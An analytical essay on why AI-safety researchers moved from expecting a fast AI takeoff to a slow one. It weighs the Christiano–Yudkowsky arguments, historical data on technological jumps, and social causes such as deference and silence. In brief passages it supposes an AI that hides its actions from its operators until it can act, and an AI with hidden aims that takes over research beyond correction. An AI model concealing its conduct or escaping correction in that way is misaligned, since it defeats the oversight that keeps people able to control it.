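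Fujimura's account differs from a cascade because the scientists had found work they could do and weren't just copying an opinion. But a theory can be easy to use without being true, and one that yields publishable experiments may become more popular than a better one that yields none. The comparison with a forecast about AI is loose, since a view about takeoff is not a laboratory technique. It holds only to the extent that the view made certain experiments seem worthwhile, or the experiments made the view attractive.

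### Why a social cause does not make a belief false

A scientific bandwagon can form around a correct theory, as it did with oncogenes. How the theory spread had no bearing on what the genes do, and the publisher's summary of Fujimura's later book, *Crafting Science*, still describes proto-oncogenes as pieces of DNA now thought to make normal cells cancerous.

Everyone holds many true beliefs for social reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that few people have checked for themselves that the earth is round, and most accept it because others do. Even in the urn example, people who copy are right more often than people who refuse to copy. Arguing that a belief must be false because of its origin is the genetic fallacy.

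Social causes can make other people's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose someone would have endorsed slow takeoff to keep a job, whether or not it was true. Their endorsement then gives an outsider no evidence either way. If the outsider thought slow takeoff 60 per cent likely based on the arguments, they should still think so after learning why this person agreed. They shouldn't drop to 40 per cent for that reason, or go up to 90 per cent because a hundred such people agreed.

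People may recite a good argument for a view even though they adopted the view from a friend and learned the argument afterwards. To find out why they believed it, one has to look at what they did and when.

### Five signs

The models suggest five things to check. None of them settles the matter alone.

| What to check | If evidence led | If fashion led |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Belief moves after the evidence or argument appears | Belief moves first and the reasons come later |
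| Who changed | Existing members change their minds | The membership changes, or members copy a few leaders |
| Separate groups | Groups with little contact reach the same view | Views follow friendships, employers and funders |
| Critics | Members answer the best objections | Members ignore critics, or critics stop speaking |
| Later evidence | Belief moves again, roughly in proportion | Belief stays put or swings on little |

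The timing of a change in view is the easiest sign to misread. An argument can reasonably change someone's mind without new data, so the dates of arguments matter as well as the dates of experiments. Publication dates can mislead, since arguments such as Christiano's may circulate privately first. Someone who held a view before the evidence arrived may have predicted well. It helps to know whether they said beforehand what they expected to see and what would change their mind.

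The share of a field that holds a view can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30 of a field's 40 members expect a fast takeoff, and then 60 more people join, of whom 12 expect one. The share expecting a fast takeoff falls from 75 to 42 per cent. Such a shift can look like a change of fashion even if the newcomers know something the older members don't, as the outsiders in Azoulay and colleagues' study perhaps did. If forty people do change their minds in the same month, they may have read a decisive argument, or they may have heard that a respected colleague had changed theirs. To tell which, we need to know why they changed their minds as well as how many did.

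Tonsillectomy is a clear case of separate groups failing to converge. For decades, doctors removed children's tonsils more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that in 1938 some English regions had half the national rate of tonsillectomy and others had three times the national rate. By the late 1960s and 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. In England, investigators could find nothing except medical opinion to explain the differences. If evidence had guided the doctors, their rates should have been more alike. Convergence is harder to interpret in a small field, because two organisations that share a funder and have read the same essays are not really independent.

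Critics are informative mainly when they have had a fair chance to speak. If members of the field restate an objection in terms the critic accepts and then answer it, evidence is probably playing some part in the consensus. A critic who goes silent may have changed their mind, lost interest, or worried about losing a grant. The geneticists of 1956 show how a group can look united while its members still disagree in private. It therefore helps to know whether critics could keep working in the field, and whether they said different things in private.

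The best sign that a consensus is built on evidence seems to be that opinion changes when new evidence arrives. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where a hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. Between 1945 and 1947 the share of farmers growing it rose from nothing to 60 per cent. Two years later it had fallen to 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Imitation may have played a part in the rise, but the villagers still responded to what they learned from eating the corn.

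But a cascade can also turn quickly. It stays fragile however many people join it, because it still rests on the first few signals, whereas agreement that comes from fear of punishment or a wish to fit in gets firmer as more people join. In the urn example, showing everybody one contrary ball is enough to make the next person consult their own again. The 1992 paper gives an example in which the right answer has a 5 per cent chance of changing after a hundred people have chosen. A group that could see all the earlier evidence would reverse itself about 5 per cent of the time. A group that could see only earlier choices would do so more than 9 per cent of the time, often when only people's confidence in the old answer had changed. A quick reversal therefore doesn't prove that a field was following the evidence. One has to ask what new finding prompted it, and whether that finding was strong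 enough to justify such a large change.

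## The case that argument persuaded the field

The simplest explanation of the shift is that Christiano made a good case for slow takeoff and the people who read it changed their minds. He published the case in February 2018 as an essay, along with a short forum post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*. In the post, he wrote that lots of people in AI safety had "strongly opposing views" that he did not really understand. He listed their arguments as best he could, answered each one and asked for better versions.

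Some readers said at the time that the post had changed their views. One now leaned towards a continuous takeoff, mainly because they had never noticed how little evolution had selected chimpanzees for general intelligence. Another moved away from that view because they had expected a stronger case from someone who had thought about it so carefully. Both seem to have been weighing the post's arguments. Whether those arguments were good enough to persuade most of the field depends on how well they stand up to the replies.

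### The slightly worse version

Christiano argues that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself, and that an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would affect the world almost as much. If both are true, somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and it will transform the economy before the extremely powerful one arrives. Annual economic growth would then have to pass through 30 per cent on its way from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent.

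Christiano argued that the profit motive would make takeoff slow. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He reasoned that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because they could earn enormous profits during those six months. This argument requires many capable people to be looking for such opportunities, and Christiano thought they would be, because he expected people to see powerful AI coming and invest heavily.

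Several of Christiano's answers reuse the first premise. Some people expected a leap once an AI could improve itself, and he replied that a worse AI would come first and improve itself more slowly. Others expected powerful AI to spread through the economy much faster than existing systems, and he replied that intermediate systems would spread at an intermediate speed. Anyone who doubts that the worse version will matter is therefore likely to find several of his answers unconvincing.

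Yudkowsky did doubt it. In September 2021, he went through Christiano's essay point by point at the request of the safety researcher Richard Ngo, then argued with Christiano online for about two hours. The transcript is part of the series known as the MIRI conversations. Yudkowsky largely accepted that precursors exist. He said that there was an almost critical pile before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, and that it existed an hour earlier.

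He rejected the idea that a precursor's effect is proportional to how advanced it is. A system can contain 95 per cent of its successor's technology and have far less than 95 per cent of its effect. He asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

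He gave reasons to expect the same of AI. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it would get caught, but one that can hide everything may act at once. Its behaviour can therefore change abruptly even if its ability to hide improves smoothly. He also thought that laws and institutions block most moderate improvements. By his account, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He therefore expected world output to stay on its usual path until an AI was powerful enough to get round these obstacles altogether.

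Christiano thought it improbable that the whole world would refuse to build more factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips. He conceded that a fast takeoff would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. Yudkowsky's point about regulation counts against the forecast of a four-year doubling in world output much more than it counts against gradual progress in the technology. On the technology, Christiano replied that if the final system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first.

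They also disagreed about how well an industry searches for good ideas. Yudkowsky said that in Christiano's picture, nobody could spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to powerful AI unless someone else had already spent $100 million on it. He thought that inventions often come from a neglected part of a busy field. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built it, but by his account no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build anything like it.

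Christiano thought AlphaGo showed what happens when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He didn't expect that to happen with powerful AI, because by then a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. So his forecast of gradual progress depends partly on a forecast about investment, which could be wrong even if he is right about how technology usually develops.

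### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison is about feedback as well as precursors. In a pile, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons in all before the reaction dies out. That makes 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1.001 the sum has no limit, and after 10,000 generations each one is about 22,000 times as large as the first. The builders can raise *k* smoothly through all these values and still get a very abrupt result.

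Christiano had written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered that this may be true but useless, because the mediocre AI might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one. He is right at least that, mathematically, gradual changes in a self-reinforcing system need not produce gradual changes in what it does.

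AI research may not resemble a pile just below criticality. Christiano pointed out that people are already improving AI at some rate. If people contribute *x* to progress and AI contributes *y*, total progress is *x* + *y*, and AI takes over as the main source of progress when *y* catches up with *x*. At that point AI contributes about as much as people do, so total progress has not suddenly become thousands of times faster. He imagined AI first doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months, and again three months after that. He asked why AI should overtake people only when it doubles in capability every ten seconds, and not when it doubles every year.

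Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how anyone would measure AI progress. He had a rough feeling that it had gone faster between 2015 and 2017 than between 2018 and 2020, but could not say what exactly had been faster. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task needs as methods improve. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting but not obviously relevant.

Christiano's reply seems better if AI and people make roughly the same kinds of improvement, since their contributions then add up. It is weaker if, as Yudkowsky thought, an AI can do something that people cannot, such as copying itself and experimenting on the copies. In 2021 nobody had observed an AI doing much of its own research, so neither of them could point to an example.

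### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff came from the rise of humans over chimpanzees, an example Yudkowsky had already used in 2008. If AI systems stay at chimpanzee level until shortly before they reach human level, they will be of little use until then, and takeoff will be fast.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives rough numbers for this. The step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about seven million years, or 1.4 per cent of the roughly 500 million years since animals diversified in the Cambrian period. The same share of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. The comparison is very forced, as the essay admits, but a year would be too short for a four-year doubling.

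Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on making tools, doing science or building up a culture, so there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at all three but that selection would not have favored. Even when such abilities would help a group, selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge on. Once conditions changed and these abilities became advantageous, they could improve very quickly.

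AI developers, unlike evolution, want useful systems all along, so Christiano expected an AI at the chimpanzee's stage to look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought such a system, introduced into the world of 2018, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would not have waited. Alexander writes that Christiano convinced him not to give the chimpanzee example too much weight.

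Yudkowsky thought this answer missed the point of the example. Natural selection works by adding genes, and relatively few separate us from chimpanzees. A small change to a brain can therefore open up an enormous range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved to chip flint and outwit other humans could also build nuclear plants. AI developers may come across a similar change, and he saw no reason to expect them to find a series of half-useful versions first.

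*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's answer into two claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The essay gives this about a 50 per cent chance, because culture may not be worth much to an animal that copies badly. If each copy of a skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a chain of learners lasts ten steps on average, and at 95 per cent it lasts twenty. Since halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, the value of culture could rise sharply as other abilities improve, even under constant selection.

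The other claim is that AI developers will keep finding and pursuing every simple but powerful improvement, which has a probability of about 30 per cent in the essay's estimate. Researchers overlook things too, as when the field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of a modern system's design to an automatic training process and may not know how to specify the abilities they want, in which case training might miss the same kinds of thing that evolution did. If Christiano's answer needs both claims and they are independent, the two estimates imply about a 15 per cent chance that it is fully right.

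That doesn't make a fast takeoff 85 per cent likely, because the rise of humans is a single case and AI may develop differently for other reasons. The essay moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff and called Christiano's answer plausible, "but far from fully convincing". Christiano had shown that the best example of a leap might not apply to AI. Someone who had relied heavily on that example would have been right to become less confident, but not to disregard the example.

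### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano also claimed that history supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Katja Grace and her colleagues had been collecting evidence on this for several years. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they expanded until 2020, they looked for inventions that seemed likely to have broken a trend. They used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions, for which they offered rewards. They then chose related measures, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day, and favoured those with good historical records.

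The team expressed the size of a jump in years of progress. Suppose a quantity had been growing by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. The increase of 200 would have taken a century at the old rate. It took five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. The team recorded every jump worth more than ten years and classed those worth at least a hundred as large. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning it clearly departed from the earlier trend and was not noise in a patchy record.

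The team found 88 jumps in 38 trends, 39 of them large. Most were not robust. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust, including the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition showed no such jump either when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012, although the team had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

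The chance that a new technology will make a large jump is probably lower than 32 per cent. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because the team deliberately looked for trends with jumps in them. The 32 per cent also covers a jump at any point in a trend's recorded history, which is sometimes thousands of years. On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or about a 1 per cent chance of one in a decade.

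The question for AI is whether a jump happens around the time it reaches human level, so the lower figure seems more relevant. But that figure would be too low if jumps tend to happen when people are trying many new methods. After the 2021 conversations, one reader surveyed 50 technologies without picking out likely cases and found big jumps in 12 of them, or 24 per cent. Rohin Shah thought the starting figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5 per cent. He said that the field was already 60 years old, that nothing in it resembled the new physics behind the atomic bomb, and that a jump near human level is a much more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

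The investigation also supports Christiano in a less obvious way. The team sorted its measures by how closely they matched people's goals.

| What the trend measured | Example | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| One technical quantity | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
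| Everything else | Total books produced | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Large jumps were common in single features but absent from the measures of how well a product did its main job. One would expect this from Christiano's answer about chimpanzees, in which he claimed that sudden changes mostly happen in things nobody is directly trying to improve. But six trends is a very small sample, and the team's choice of what to measure could easily have affected the result.

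Nuclear weapons show the same difference. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts counts this as roughly 7,000 years of progress, but found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. Grace notes that the bomb used a newly discovered source of energy and came out of a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Christiano said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were nearly as strong as the arguments for expecting a jump from nuclear weapons.

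Yudkowsky could have cited some of the other cases in support. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but until then none could fly the 1,600 miles or so of the crossing. Grace thinks that if the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Once aeroplanes could fly far enough, years of improvement in their speed appeared in the record of crossing speeds all at once. AI systems could likewise improve steadily at many things and suddenly become able to do a whole job when they acquire the last missing skill.

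The size of a jump depends on what trend people expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing at a constant percentage rate. But the largest warships had been growing faster and faster, and if that acceleration was the real trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Christiano expects economic growth to accelerate in a similar way, so he might see a continuation of the trend where someone else would see a break.

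The historical evidence suggests that large jumps are uncommon, especially in measures of what people want. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that AI will progress gradually, though a moderately good argument about AI itself could outweigh this evidence.

### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the investigation's four main authors but thought continuity was the wrong thing to argue about. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he focused more on the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a company might put an AI with hidden aims in charge of its research and lose any real chance of correcting it long before the AI affected the economy.

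One reader of the essay wondered whether share prices would give an earlier warning, since investors might bid up companies such as Google in anticipation. Prices might rise early, but they would not show how much time was left to act.

In Christiano's own illustration, AI research doubles in speed after twelve months, then after six, then after three and so on, so most of the change could be over within two years even though progress is continuous. For world output to double over four years beforehand, AI would have to transform the economy well before it began speeding up research this much. Yudkowsky's objections about regulation and slow adoption apply to the prediction of this earlier economic transformation.

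Later writers on slow takeoff also concede that it could be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no gaps but is very steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that about three years will pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and less than another year before AI is well beyond human ability.

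Kokotajlo's objection is compatible with Christiano's premises, but it makes them less reassuring. Someone could accept all of them and still need to prepare for a fast takeoff, because the useful warning signs might come too late. Anyone who concluded from continuous progress that we would have time to respond needed a further argument about institutions.

### How far the arguments should have moved people

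Christiano gave people a good reason to stop treating a sudden leap as the default. He showed that the usual arguments for a leap relied on an extra assumption, such as a threshold, a neglected idea or a long delay in putting AI to use, which their supporters had not established.

Yudkowsky complained that the essay assumed smooth progress and then asked whether each argument against it was conclusive. He imagined an opposite essay that assumed fast takeoff and showed that each argument for slow takeoff might fail. The complaint is partly fair, because much depends on which view bears the burden of proof. The historical study makes gradual progress the more reasonable starting assumption, but not by enough to settle the matter.

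Suppose that Christiano's arguments, taken together, should triple a reader's odds in favour of slow takeoff. A reader who had thought it 50 per cent likely should now think it 75 per cent likely. One who had started at 20 per cent should move to 43 per cent, and one who had started at 10 per cent should move to 25 per cent. The last two would still expect a fast takeoff. Arguments of this strength would persuade people near the middle but leave a substantial minority expecting a fast takeoff, unless very few people had been confident of one to begin with.

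Researchers can agree almost unanimously that a slow takeoff is more likely even if each of them gives it only a 60 to 80 per cent chance. Christiano was in that range, since he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His arguments can justify that kind of agreement, but not treating fast takeoff as refuted, and anyone who did so was more confident than Christiano, who had supposedly convinced them.

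New observations could not have done much to close the gap, because the two sides disagreed about very little that anyone could check soon. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on and stopped for the night without agreeing on anything. Christiano guessed that OpenAI's programming system, Codex, might quickly reach revenue of somewhat under $10 million a year and then double it every year. Yudkowsky said he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that". He would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or taken a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that someone who makes so few predictions in advance cannot claim afterwards that events proved him right. By the same reasoning, a few years of steady progress could not have done much to prove Yudkowsky wrong. Later in the discussions they found one question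 on which their forecasts differed, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8 per cent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent, but the question could take years to settle.

The dates also fit poorly with the claim that a full debate persuaded the field. AI Impacts finished expanding its investigation in April 2020, and Yudkowsky's point-by-point reply came three and a half years after Christiano's essay. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls Christiano's answer about chimpanzees influential and says it is disappointing that so few people had engaged with it. Yudkowsky's older writings were available, but for replies to the new arguments, people who made up their minds in 2018 or 2019 had to rely largely on Christiano's own list of the other side's beliefs. He had told readers he suspected that the list left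 out the most important reasons.

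## The case that deference, status and silence carried the view

In 2018 and 2019, readers could find a detailed case for slow takeoff and hardly any reply to it. Some people in the field think this imbalance did more to spread Christiano's view than his arguments did. On their account, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped defending sudden takeoff. Slow takeoff also sounded like the opinion of people who understood how companies and governments work, which made it embarrassing to reject. Newcomers who could not judge the arguments adopted the view of researchers they trusted.

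Silence, status and deference could each have spread the view on its own, but people would have responded differently to a good answer to Christiano in each case. If they accepted slow takeoff because nobody had answered him, a good answer should have won some of them back. It would have made much less difference to people who were worried about looking naive. People who were deferring would have waited to see what the researchers they trusted thought of it.

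### Winning by default

The plainest statement of the silence explanation is a forum comment, apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo, written after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Kokotajlo was discussing why people had stopped worrying mainly about Bostrom and Yudkowsky's catastrophe, in which one project's AI takes over the world. Many now worried about Christiano's scenario, in which obedient AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they want. Kokotajlo suspected some optimism bias, but thought it mattered more that Christiano had written several detailed posts while Yudkowsky and Bostrom had gone quiet, so Christiano won "by default". He did not believe that people had weighed all the arguments and found the newer scenario more likely. He partly blamed himself, because he had considered writing a point-by-point response but never did, even after people began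 asking on the forum whether one existed.

His explanation was about kinds of catastrophe more than speed. But when his correspondent asked specifically about takeoff, he said that many people now expected plenty of frightening warnings before any disaster, which suggested that they expected a slower takeoff than the arguments justified. He thought Christiano and Grace had shown that slow takeoff deserved serious consideration, but not that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were probably wrong.

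Forum discussions from the time support part of this. On 21 April 2019, fourteen months after Christiano and AI Impacts published their arguments, a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had rebutted them. The user wrote that the longer the arguments went unanswered, the less weight they gave to the possibility that fast-takeoff advocates were right. Another researcher said they were in a similar position and already took continuous takeoff as a premise in most of their work. A separate question titled *Responses to Christiano on takeoff speeds?* appeared on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research.

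The silence was not complete. In 2018 Rob Bensinger of MIRI had posted *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which contained short remarks by Yudkowsky and by Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. Yudkowsky welcomed Grace's article, said that many steps in the argument needed spelling out, and hoped to write more soon. Soares thought people had misunderstood his position. He expected new systems that improved much more steeply than the old ones, as Google's search engine must have done between not working and working a little. His position did not require any one system to leap ahead while it was learning. Grace replied that she had always meant one system doing much better than the system before it. She and Soares nearly agreed on what the question was, but no long exchange followed.

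Bensinger also answered the April 2019 question. He said that MIRI had not had time to write a full response because it was trying to keep its researchers on technical work, and that its silence did not mean Yudkowsky and Soares now agreed with Christiano. When someone asked again later, he still had no long reply. Yudkowsky finally went through the essay in the 2021 MIRI conversations.

A reader can reasonably treat silence as evidence, but it counts for less when a reply was unlikely anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a good rebuttal exists. If one does, MIRI has a 50 per cent chance of publishing it within fourteen months. If none does, there is still a 10 per cent chance that MIRI publishes something that looks good. Fourteen months of silence should then lower the reader's estimate from 50 to 36 per cent. If the reader learns how little time MIRI had for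 writing, and so puts the chance that it would have published a good rebuttal at only 20 per cent, the same silence lowers the estimate to 47 per cent. After Bensinger's explanation, people had little reason to keep counting the silence against fast takeoff.

Less prominent people did offer arguments in the 2019 discussion. Lukas Gloor suggested that knowing how to learn might have a threshold. He imagined giving many copies of his twelve-year-old self, and separately many copies of his nineteen-year-old self, a thousand years to study the internet. He thought the twelve-year-olds would probably produce nothing useful but the nineteen-year-olds just might, and he saw no reason why the change between those ages had to be gradual. He also asked readers who found his sketch unconvincing not to count that against fast takeoff, because he did not know whether committed advocates of fast takeoff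 would argue the same way.

Søren Elverlin, who had presented Christiano's essay to a reading group, reported that the group thought the essay conflated speed, continuity and locality. He also cited a series of faster methods for multiplying matrices as an example of insights that had suddenly made a hard problem easy. Christiano replied that one of these methods, Strassen's algorithm, was slower than the textbook method for every matrix that computers could handle in the 1970s.

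So people were arguing about takeoff in public, but readers were waiting for answers from other people. The user who asked the question had wanted rebuttals that were by established researchers, longer than a comment or otherwise convincing. MIRI's silence mattered as much as it did partly because readers gave extra weight to prominent names, so the silence explanation partly depends on deference.

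The silence also left people unsure what they were rejecting. Kokotajlo and his correspondent had both read *Superintelligence* but disagreed about what the older view was. The correspondent thought it required a final piece of deep mathematics that would let one team build a powerful AI, while Kokotajlo had always understood it to require only that one project be far enough ahead of the others. The correspondent noted that Yudkowsky had stopped writing about the mathematics of intelligence some time after 2011 and began talking about very large neural networks around 2016, without saying which of his old arguments about takeoff he still accepted. Both wished that Bostrom had said what he thought most likely. Kokotajlo could see why he hadn't, since people hold a failed forecast against its author but admire someone who makes only vague ones. A reader in 2019 who dismissed the idea of a lone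 team with a brilliant insight may therefore have been rejecting a view that fast-takeoff advocates no longer held.

Optimism bias is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's explanation. People were presumably as prone to wishful thinking in 2014 as in 2019, so the bias cannot by itself explain why their views changed. It might explain why they accepted a more hopeful view once somebody had developed one, although people still lose control of the future in Christiano's scenario.

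The number of people who returned to Yudkowsky's view after he replied could have shown whether silence had made the slow-takeoff view popular. But OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year after the conversations appeared, so the effect of his arguments is now hard to separate from the effect of the new AI systems.

### Sounding sophisticated

The charge about status comes from a 2023 LessWrong comment, apparently by Thane Ruthenis. Someone had written that a gradual takeoff with many powerful AI systems seemed both more desirable and more likely, and Ruthenis singled out the word "seems". Ruthenis argued that gradual takeoff feels modern, realistic and pleasingly complicated because it takes account of how society works. Sudden takeoff feels like a crude early draft, perhaps borrowed from *The Terminator* to get people interested, and anyone who still believes in it looks immature. Ruthenis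 found this impression hard to argue against because sudden takeoff was "so low-status", even though its supporters did not think anyone had refuted it.

Ruthenis added that people could also have valid reasons to expect gradual takeoff. The person who had prompted the comment denied having dismissed fast takeoff because it sounded absurd. Ruthenis replied that the comment was not aimed at them and described only a general impression of how the two views felt socially.

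In an earlier exchange, from about 2021, a LessWrong writer talked about fast takeoff in roughly this way, describing Yudkowsky's picture of a single self-improving AI as "later overturned by some applied ML researchers". A reader objected that many people still held Yudkowsky's view and that "overturned" made the matter sound settled. The writer offered "rebutted and reframed in finer detail", the reader suggested "disputed", and the writer agreed at once to change it. The original wording did treat an open disagreement as over, but the reader, who thought gradual takeoff had majority support on LessWrong, was still willing to object in public.

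Neither exchange shows that status changed anyone's mind. Ruthenis was on the side that had lost ground, and losing an argument can feel like losing status, whatever the reason. The comment also came five years after Christiano's essay, so it is poor evidence of how the idea of a fast takeoff came across in 2018. It would be much better evidence if someone had found the case for fast takeoff more convincing but kept quiet, or claimed to believe the opposite, to avoid looking foolish.

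The reply to Ruthenis, apparently by Christiano, suggests that fast takeoff had a problem besides its image. Christiano asked what counted as the first artificial general intelligence, the system that was supposed to explode. He thought the view was becoming less plausible as developers built more general systems that did not explode, but only slowly, because its meaning was unclear. He expected AI to get gradually better at research, eventually helping more than doubling the speed of human labour would. The main question for him was how long it would take to get from that point to a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star. He guessed 2 to 8 years but considered anything from 2 months to 20 years plausible.

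Ruthenis answered that an AI is either general or not, much as a computing system either can or cannot run every possible program, and that a system that fell just short would be far more limited. Christiano pointed out that people solve new problems largely by trial and error and by copying what has worked for others. He suggested that a language model that reasoned step by step might be able to do the same, and asked how Ruthenis had decided that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, was not already general.

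As a possible test of sudden takeoff, Ruthenis suggested explaining the rules of a new board game, about as complex as chess, to an AI and seeing whether it played as well as an average human beginner. If an AI had that kind of ability and no intelligence explosion followed, that would count against sudden takeoff. But Ruthenis could not say how different the game had to be from existing ones, and mostly did not expect to find any such test convincing before the evidence was overwhelming. A reader who cared nothing for status could still prefer Christiano's view after this exchange, because Christiano had given a range of dates and Ruthenis had struggled to say what observation would prove sudden takeoff wrong.

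### Whom people deferred to

Garfinkel complained about deference in the 2020 online discussion where he and Max Daniel compared memories. The discussion drew on an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel felt that something had gone wrong with how the community formed its views, though he was unsure what. He did not think new evidence could explain the whole change. People could have published many of the influential arguments for continuous progress more than a decade earlier, and in some cases they had. Machine learning had also largely replaced older approaches to AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out, so its rise was not new evidence either.

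Garfinkel thought people had been too deferential and should have put more effort into criticising the classic arguments in the years just after the book appeared. He agreed with another participant that people often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members were. But he was mainly trying to explain why people took so long to question the older view. The deference he described seems to have protected the fast-takeoff view at least as much as it later helped the slow-takeoff view.

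Daniel remembered some bizarre cases of deference, especially in 2016 and to a lesser extent in 2017. People would hear a short, cryptic remark third-hand, attributed to a presumed authority, and interpret it at length. At one point the people around him were troubled that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", although it was unclear who these people were or how short their timelines were. He thought he and the others would usually have done better to take an online course in machine learning, look up some facts or write their thoughts down. His account is vivid evidence that people in the field relied on rumour, but the rumour he described was about timelines. Rumours about takeoff may have spread in the same way, though he did not mention any.

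In at least one case, deference slowed the move towards slow takeoff. The researcher who was already using continuous takeoff as a working premise in 2019 basically accepted the arguments for it, but had not fully adopted the conclusion because many other people still believed in fast takeoff.

The reader who objected to "overturned" in 2021 offered better evidence that people followed Christiano. That reader had the impression that gradual takeoff had gone from a minority to a majority position on LessWrong, primarily because of Christiano. But this would have happened whether people found his arguments convincing or simply trusted him. People who trusted him without reading him closely could easily have become more confident in the view than he was.

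People's reports about their own reasoning are the strongest evidence here. Someone who writes that they are giving less weight to fast takeoff because nobody has replied is describing their reasoning at the time, in a way that isn't especially flattering. This shows that silence influenced at least one person. Kokotajlo's claim that other people were optimistic and Ruthenis's claim that gradual takeoff had an unfair social advantage are much weaker evidence, because neither could know how those people reasoned and both disagreed with the view they were explaining. The lack of confessions doesn't show that deference was rare, since people who deferred may sincerely remember being persuaded.

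Such testimony also cannot show how common any of these causes was, because it comes from a handful of discussions among people who like arguing on forums. Even Kokotajlo's correspondent, who largely accepted his account, did not know how many safety workers had changed their minds and how many had entered the field with different views.

### Whether the older view was the fashion

The main reply to these charges is that fast takeoff had become popular in the same way. It rested on the work of a few writers, and Garfinkel's complaint implies that their admirers did too little to test it. If so, the later shift may have corrected an earlier fashion. Silence had also helped the older view. Hanson criticised *Superintelligence* in a review, but by Garfinkel's account the book faced too little criticism in its first few years, so Bostrom was winning by default until Christiano and Grace published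 replies. Some critics never wrote up their full case. One, who called Yudkowsky's scenario implausible, had often objected to it in online discussions but admitted to not having set out the objections at length.

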